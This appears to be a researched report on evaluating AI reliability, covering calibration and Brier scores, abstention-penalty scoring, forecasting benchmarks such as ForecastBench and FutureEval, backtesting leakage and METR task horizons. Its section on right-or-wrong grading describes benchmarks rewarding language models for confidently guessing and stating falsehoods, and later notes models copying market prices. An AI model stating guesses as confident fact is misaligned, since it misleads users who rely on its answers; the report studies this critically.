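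A simpler check is to compare a system's Brier score with a(1 − a), the score it would get by always stating its own average accuracy, a. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer's 0.105. But Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by always stating that figure. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 the same way. Varying their confidence between questions therefore reduced the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by 0.04. This is weak evidence about people in general, because there was only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, but it undercuts the suggestion that these models matched or exceeded human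 calibration.

The benchmark compares models against a score of 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Five of the 15 models did worse. Agent A would also do worse, scoring 0.21 despite perfect calibration, because the uncertainty term is larger at 70% accuracy than at 25%. That term alone cannot explain Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, since the model would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time.

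### Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for recognising a doubtful case and declining it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they select for guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

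One proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. With a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. A single threshold tests only whether confidence is on the correct side of that threshold, but averaging suitably scaled scores over all thresholds gives the Brier score.

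*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

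Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. It lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. At zero, however, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain, so that result is weaker than it sounds. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

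Training experiments support the claim that rewards affect guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that rewards an admission of uncertainty as much as a correct answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small model that had rarely abstained, declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia set, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. However, these experiments changed the training reward, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that a change in benchmark scoring affects training directly only where the benchmark is also used as training data. Elsewhere, it can affect training only through developers' wish to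 do well on leaderboards.

It is also unclear whether models can follow a stated penalty. The four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but when Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with the same kind of rule, they responded mainly to the wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding the instruction "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The rate had little room left to rise, but the same change in threshold added at most 3.4 points in four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions. The threshold made little difference even when the prompt included the probability that the model's answer was right. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model is taking the penalty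 into account.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that some errors do more harm than others. An airline could at least choose a threshold from its own costs. If a wrong refund costs nine times as much as a correct automatic refund saves, the agent should pay only when the refund is more than 90% likely to be correct.

One leaderboard already penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual test whose score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. It got 79% of the questions right, so it got about 12% wrong and gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong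 answer to 4% of the questions it didn't get right.

Which model is preferable depends on how serious an error is. With a penalty of 9, Fable's answers would score about −29, although it might have abstained more if the prompt had stated that penalty. The 4% figure, which the board calls the hallucination rate, also needs to be read alongside another measure, since a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8%, and a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%.

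### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose that B gives 90% confidence to refunds for simple cancellations and 20% to those for group bookings, and that a storm raises group bookings from 30% to 70% of requests. If the success rate on each kind stays the same, the overall rate falls from 70% to 34%. A still states 70%, which was accurate only for the original mix, so its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.36. B's error rises only from 0.09 to 0.11, because its confidence depends on the kind of request.

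Real models' calibration also varies with the kind of question. On ConfidenceBench, nearly all models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. On questions designed to be answerable only by someone who was there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day, they tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right far more often. Each of the four kinds of question makes up a quarter of the test, and a different split would produce different overall scores. Li and colleagues found similar variation in forecasting, where Claude Opus 4.1's Brier score was 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, though some of that gap may come from the uncertainty term.

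Moon tested whether a correction for miscalibration carries over from one set of questions to another. Moon used questions with known answers to convert each model's P(True) into an estimated chance of being right, then gave the model's answer only if that estimate exceeded a threshold. When Moon fitted the conversion on the same mix of questions as the test, a 75% threshold let through 17% of answers, and 82% of those were right. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a trivia set whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones, the threshold let through 29% of answers. Fewer than 75% of those were right, so the rule did worse than answering nothing. A conversion fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was overcautious but did not do worse than answering nothing.

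The airline would therefore need to have its staff determine the correct outcomes for a set of its own requests, fit any correction on those, and do this again when the requests change. It would also need to check enough requests. For one of Moon's models, the 75% rule did worse than answering nothing when fitted on 100 labelled questions, but better than answering nothing when fitted on 200.

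## Accuracy in forecasting real events

The benchmarks described so far have answer keys that can leak into a model's training data. Questions about the future avoid this problem because their answers do not exist yet. If a tester asks in June whether a central bank will cut interest rates in September, no model can have memorised the answer, and the tester can score the model's probability with the Brier score once the bank decides. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) built *ForecastBench* entirely from such questions. They distrusted tests on past events that occurred after a model's training cutoff, because cutoff dates are only estimates and later training can add newer facts.

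A good forecasting score is direct evidence only about forecasting. To treat it as evidence about the refund agent, the airline must also assume that whatever makes a system good at judging the odds of an election makes it dependable at other work. This is plausible in one respect, since an agent that gives a refund an 80% chance of being correct is forecasting the accuracy of its own work. But a forecaster submits one number per question and is scored on the average over hundreds of questions, while the refund agent has to follow rules through many steps and can do real damage in a single case.

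### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench using software that updates a bank of questions every night, adding new questions, recording outcomes, and dropping questions that are settled or badly formed. Market questions come from four platforms where people bet on or predict events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether US authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The software writes dataset questions by filling templates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. One was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average.

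Every two weeks the institute releases 500 questions, half of them market questions and half dataset questions. Each market question requires one forecast. Each dataset question requires up to eight, with forecast horizons (the time between a forecast and the event that settles it) from a week to ten years. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models without tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows models to be used with any additional software and gives them the market price from about ten days before the deadline.

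The human scores come from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each person received 20 of 200 questions, and the benchmark uses the median answer for each. The superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122.

Newer models answer different questions, so their raw scores aren't comparable with those from 2024. For market questions, ForecastBench adjusts each forecaster's Brier score by subtracting that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates this adjustment for the 57 resolved market questions from the human round. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where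 a negative score means they beat the market. Comparing adjusted scores across years assumes that market prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates skill and difficulty together:

score of forecaster i on question j = forecaster effect_i + question effect_j + error

An old model can link the superforecasters to a new model if it answered some of the same questions as each. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so comparing them depends entirely on such links. Adjusting the scores seems to make the rankings more accurate. In the institute's simulations, as Dominus recounts, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

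A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. Even then, only around 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

### How FutureEval works

Metaculus, one of the four platforms, runs its own contest between AI systems and people, called FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its platform, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Their contest was private, so the bots couldn't copy from it. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the professionals' three days, so they had slightly fresher news.

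Metaculus picks a team of ten bots using only the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares them:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

The two probabilities are those each team gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.80), or about −29. A score of zero means a tie. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

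Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the professionals gave an event a 10% chance, the bots gave it 1%, and it happened, the bots would score −230. That alone would lower their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points. The same mistake would worsen their average Brier score, relative to the professionals', by less than 0.002.

### The record since 2024

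In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A linear extrapolation from the scores of successive models gave November 2026 as the estimated date when models would match superforecasters, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Claims of parity with superforecasters came before the date given by the central estimate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, relied partly on startup founders' accounts of their trading profits, which are weak evidence because founders who lost money are less likely to talk about it. Two weeks later, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically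 indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

FutureEval shows a similar change. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, gives the intervals for the first four seasons in the table, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score.

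| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, calculated from the p-value |

In the summer season, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster, writes that a year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He now thinks they are close. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in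 the outcome, though he also had an interest in his earlier prediction being right.

### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean equal

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The institute calculated p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers conventionally conclude that there is a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05, so none of these systems has been shown to differ from the superforecasters. But a test with too little data will usually miss a real difference.

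ForecastBench's 2024 study could detect fairly small differences because people and models answered the same questions. The intervals for the superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and the public (0.101 to 0.141) overlapped, but the gap was still highly significant because an unexpectedly hard question worsened both groups' scores and so had less effect on the difference between them. The 2026 comparison has no shared questions, and its human data covers only 57 resolved market questions, so a gap of the same size could more easily go undetected.

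To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. If Metaculus had chosen a margin of 5 points in either direction, the spring result would pass, since its interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer result would fail, although its average is closer to zero, because its scores varied more from question to question, which widened the interval. The spring result is therefore better evidence of near-equality, even though the summer result has a higher p-value (0.935).

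The Forecasting Research Institute said in its announcement that parity was likely, that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

### The quarrel over the human baseline

The main critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which the company published in April, makes the related point that AI developers have had two years to study the dataset questions and their sources, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

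The institute had already conceded that the baseline was old and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but by early December it had published no results from one. Until it does, nobody knows whether today's superforecasters, who can also use better AI tools, would do better than those of 2024.

The leaderboard makes the old baseline look as if it were moving. Since March 2026 it has shown a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the rescaling, which uses the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, and that average had risen. Good Judgment's April figures, 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI system, were correct at the time but can't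 be set beside the August ones. (The index also isn't a proper scoring rule, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) concedes in a correction. On a single question it depends on the absolute difference between probability and outcome, which rewards exaggeration.)

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own method depends on teams. This is only partly right, because although Karger and colleagues gave each person 20 questions to answer individually, they moved everyone into a group stage about halfway through the nine days. People could then read one another's reasoning and discuss each question. The objection about the number of forecasters is better founded. An average of eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment says that even its basic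 projects use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought the comparison was unfair to the models. It compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This objection applies to GPT-4.5 but much less to Cassi's system, which combines multiple models.

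FutureEval avoids most of these problems. Each season it compares a team of people who can talk to one another with a team of bots, on the same questions in the same week. *Not So Fast* cites it in the humans' favour, saying that Metaculus's professionals had led every season by a large margin. That was roughly true of the published seasons, but the gap narrowed to 1.25 points in the spring season, whose result came out in September. FutureEval's questions settle within months, though, and neither contest shows much about forecasts several years ahead.

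### Copying the market price

Bastani and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4.5 relied on the market prices in its prompt when it forecast market questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and for 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Staying close to the market price produces good forecasts because market prices are accurate, but it is little evidence of the model's own judgement. Human forecasters had the prices too, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

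Dominus measured how much each entry added to the price it was shown. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple testing. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without prices, barely above the score for always answering 50%. With prices they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price itself.

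The institute addresses the copying problem mostly through its scoring. The adjustment subtracts the market's own error, so a system that copies the due-date price scores exactly zero, and one that copies the older price in the prompt tends to do slightly worse. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022 (95% interval −0.040 to −0.006), so plain copying is a poor explanation for it. Dominus exempts Cassi and the superforecasters from the correction for multiple tests because other people had singled them out first. This is fair for the superforecasters, but Cassi drew attention because it topped the same leaderboard, so its result still benefits from selection.

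Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint covering 25 rounds of ForecastBench, reports that the information frontier models add to a market price has stayed near zero for two years, while superforecasters added far more in their one round. Good Judgment points to a similar result from the *Financial Times*, which tested an AI system on past decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning shows that it relied on market-based trackers.

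Some newer evidence suggests that superforecasters can still beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election and reported Brier scores of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. The comparison included no AI systems, and the company did the scoring itself. Senate races also tend to swing together, so 16 of them provide much less information than 16 unrelated events.

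Copying forecasts matters for reliability because a system can only do it when someone else has already made the forecast. There is no market price to copy for a question such as whether a particular customer is owed a refund.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Bastani and colleagues call forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence because it requires gathering data, reasoning about causes and handling probabilities. There is evidence that forecasting accuracy tracks general capability. In the original ForecastBench study, models' Brier scores correlated at −0.68 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, so the models people preferred usually made smaller forecasting errors. But in the Princeton results, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. A forecasting score that mostly follows general capability could likewise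 rise without the system becoming more dependable.

Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval tests whether good forecasters make fewer mistakes at other work. Within the tournaments, even systems that judge probabilities well have made the kinds of errors that would worry an airline. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the maker of one of the best bots traced an 80-point loss on one question to a mix-up of units, and a further loss of about 150 points to ten questions the bot had missed. Other bots mistook open questions for settled ones and submitted near-certain forecasts.

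Scoring rules can also hide such faults. ForecastBench originally replaced missing market forecasts with the crowd's forecasts. According to Dominus's figures for later systems, most would have scored better on market questions by crashing and submitting no forecast than by answering. Entries must now include forecasts for at least 95% of questions, and the benchmark fills any gaps with a forecast of 50%.

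### Forecasting growth that may stop

Even within forecasting, skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. The models had to give a range of values with probabilities, where ForecastBench asks for a yes-or-no probability. Merrill and colleagues scored the ranges with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

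CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score over every threshold, and a lower total is better.

Suppose two models forecast next month's infections in a town. Both give a 70% chance of 500 cases. For the remaining 30%, one predicts 2,000 cases and the other 50,000. If the outcome is 500, both get a Brier score of 0.09 on whether cases would exceed 1,000, because both forecasts give that a 30% chance. But their CRPS values are 135 and 4,455, and the difference between the forecasts would matter to a hospital that prepared for the high one.

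Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics, showed the models 60 steps of rising cases as bare numbers, and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, so more capable models tended to be less accurate. When cases grew in a straight line before falling, the correlation was +0.61, so the fall alone doesn't explain the negative result. More capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it further, which raised the upper end of their forecast range without changing the lower end. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the rise but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

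The same pattern appeared in records of COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues had picked those cases because they knew the growth trend had broken. Their measles data are better evidence about ordinary conditions because they cover every American outbreak season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records. More capable models were better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41), a difference that an average over all horizons would obscure.

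The choice of score mattered even more. In forecasts about a simulated strategy game, for quantities that often decline, the correlation between accuracy and capability was −0.50 under CRPS and +0.50 under a Brier score calculated from the same answers at a single threshold. A leaderboard of average Brier scores would therefore rank the more capable models higher on the forecasts where their worst errors were larger. The Brier score can't exceed 1 on any question, so a forecast that is millions of times too high is penalised no more than one that falls just on the wrong side of the threshold with the same confidence. Under CRPS, however, one enormous error can dominate the average.

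It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Real forecasters usually know what their numbers represent, and telling the models helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, and saying only that the measles numbers described a communicable disease weakened the twenty-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Telling the models made no difference for hyperinflation, even though they could identify the crises when asked. Most of the tests also limited the models to minimal reasoning, but in the strategy game the effect was stronger among models that reasoned at length. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026. Researchers could check this with ForecastBench's planned questions about ranges of values.

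## Measurement over long horizons

A forecast has a long horizon when years pass before anyone can score it, and a task has one when it takes many steps, each of which can go wrong. If a model forecasts the chance of a war by 2036, the tester has to wait ten years for the outcome. If an agent moves a company's records to a new database, the tester may be able to check the result the next day, but one early mistake may have ruined everything that followed.

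### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

The last scores from ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, will arrive in 2034, too late to inform decisions about whether to use the models it tested.

Long-range forecasts also have few known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. At the time of the review, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next batch settles in 2030.

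A few dozen outcomes can't separate forecasters of similar skill. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated that a tester needs about 350 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster's true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over a market price. An advantage of 0.02 is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. The required number of questions grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

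Long-range questions also tend to depend on one another. Four of the tournament's settled questions concerned AI progress, three on benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters underestimated progress on all four, which is closer to one mistake than to four. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

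independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 350 questions are worth 19, and even an unlimited number would never be worth more than 20. Writing more questions about the same decade therefore helps very little. The tester would need more decades.

### Backtesting

Backtesting avoids the wait for outcomes by scoring a forecaster on past events while trying to hide what happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a backtest of 287 questions posed as if on 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The statistics office published that estimate on 13 August.

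Outcomes can leak into such a test in several ways. The model may have learned them in training, which no filter on its searches can undo. An old web address may now show an updated page. A search engine may rank a page highly because later events made it popular, and the summary under each result may mention those events. The filter itself can also leak the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe another system whose filter could see the correct answer and withheld a legitimate award prediction because it matched what happened. The outcome the agent was supposed to forecast therefore affected what it could read.

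The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects settled questions of the form "Will this happen by 2040?" In nearly all of these, the event happened, so a forecaster who always says yes gets a nearly perfect score. This bias is worst for the long-range questions that a tester would most like to backtest.

FABench takes up to half of each set of search results from the live web and the rest from an archive of pages captured before July, which can't contain later news. A language model that sees neither the question nor the answer screens the web pages, and in the web-only runs it withheld 16% of them. It reviewed 3,087 pages at both low and high reasoning effort, and at low effort it passed 14 pages that it judged at high effort to disclose later information. At that rate, an agent that reads a hundred screened pages has more than a one-in-three chance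 of seeing a leak, although most leaks would be unrelated to its question.

Searching improved all eight models, and the models that read the most pages gained the most. Either leakage or good research would produce that pattern. All eight also improved when they could search only the archive, which is better evidence that research helped.

The evidence that the models had not memorised the outcomes is weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that, without tools, the best model scored only 55 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. But a model that had memorised 19% of the outcomes would also score 55 if it answered those questions correctly with full confidence and answered 50% to the rest. The stronger safeguard is that all the models' main training ended before July. Each set of questions expires because later models will have been trained on the outcomes, a problem for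 which Wang and colleagues cite Paleka and colleagues.

That safeguard also limits backtesting to short horizons. The forecast date must come after the model's training data ends, and the event must already have happened. In December 2026, a tester can backtest a model whose data ends in January 2026 on forecasts up to eleven months ahead. Backtesting a ten-year forecast would require a model whose training data ended at least ten years ago.

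### Checking that forecasts agree with each other

Some errors are visible before any outcome arrives, because probabilities have to obey certain rules. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. An event can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2035. And for any events A and B,

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

A tester can ask for all the parts separately and see whether they fit.

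A forecaster who breaks the rules of probability loses accuracy whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a cure for a disease by 2030 but only a 20% chance by 2035. Replacing both numbers with 25% would improve its accuracy by lowering the sum of its two Brier scores in every case: from 1.13 to 1.125 if the cure arrives by 2030, from 0.73 to 0.625 if it arrives between the two dates, and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it doesn't arrive by 2035. A tester can therefore know in 2026 that the model could have done better, without knowing any medicine.

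Consistency checks can rule out a long-range forecaster, but passing them doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate. A model that answers 50% to every dated question and to its opposite satisfies the first two rules, though its answers carry no information. Consistent forecasts can also all be wrong together, for instance if they are all based on the assumption that AI progress will slow down and it doesn't.

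### Simulated worlds

Testers can simulate ten years in moments and replay them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a city-building game, a strategy game and a model of epidemics. They ran each simulated world to a certain point, gave 24 models a written report on its state, and asked them what would happen next. Then they usually replayed the world 1,000 times from the same point with different random events. If a fire broke out in 30 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability was about 3%.

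In the real world, a tester sees only whether the fire happened, so a good forecast can score badly through bad luck. A tester who knows the true probability q can instead score a forecast f as (f − q)², which removes that luck. Replays also let testers study causes. Lee and colleagues reran simulated epidemics with and without a vaccination campaign, which nobody can do with a real epidemic.

Forecasts of quantities got worse at longer horizons in all three simulations. In the city game, the average error nearly doubled between three and ten game years, from 0.028 to 0.050 on a normalised version of the continuous ranked probability score. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases, so it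 isn't limited to the game.

The models also overestimated the probability of rare events. In the city game, events with an average true probability of 1.5% got average forecasts of between 5% and 30%, depending on the model. More capable models overestimated less. A real-world benchmark would need a very large number of questions to show this, since most rare events don't happen.

It is difficult to generalize from these simulated worlds to the real one. A city game keeps the same rules for its whole run, while a forecast about 2036 can fail because of a new invention or a change in the law. Models' scores in the simulations correlate strongly with their results on two of three real forecasting benchmarks, at 0.90 for FutureEval and 0.86 for Prophet Arena. But the scores also correlate at 0.86 with an index of general capability. After Lee and colleagues controlled for that index, the correlations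 with real forecasting stayed positive but were no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Extrapolating from short-range accuracy

The remaining option is to trust forecasters, human or AI, who have done well on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* is a dashboard of catastrophe probabilities that several AI models produce each week. The institute calls automated forecasting a promising supplement to asking people, citing the models' near-superforecaster accuracy on ForecastBench. ForecastBench measures accuracy on questions about things like share prices and elections, and no benchmark has scored the models' forecasts of catastrophes.

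The organisers of the institute's own tournament had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views on long-range risk to believe. But when they compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Picking out the most accurate forecasters therefore wouldn't have favoured either the worried or the unworried. Accurate short-range forecasters may still be better at long-range forecasting, but nobody can tell yet because the long-range outcomes are unknown.

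Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across the settled questions, but on the four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. A good record on such questions may show little about how well a forecaster would predict a sudden change.

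AI forecasters may have the same weakness. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics this year, and AI did solve one. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, but Alexander argues that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Alexander also reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year ago on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?), they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Their skill did not carry over to a different form of question, even without a longer wait for the outcome.

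### METR's task horizon

For long tasks the outcome is available at once, and the question is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a task horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

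P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

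The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. METR also chose self-contained tasks that a computer can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the time-horizon method, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, estimates the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2023 at 131 days.

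### Where the task set stops measuring

The curve can locate a horizon only if the agent fails a fair number of the longer tasks. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

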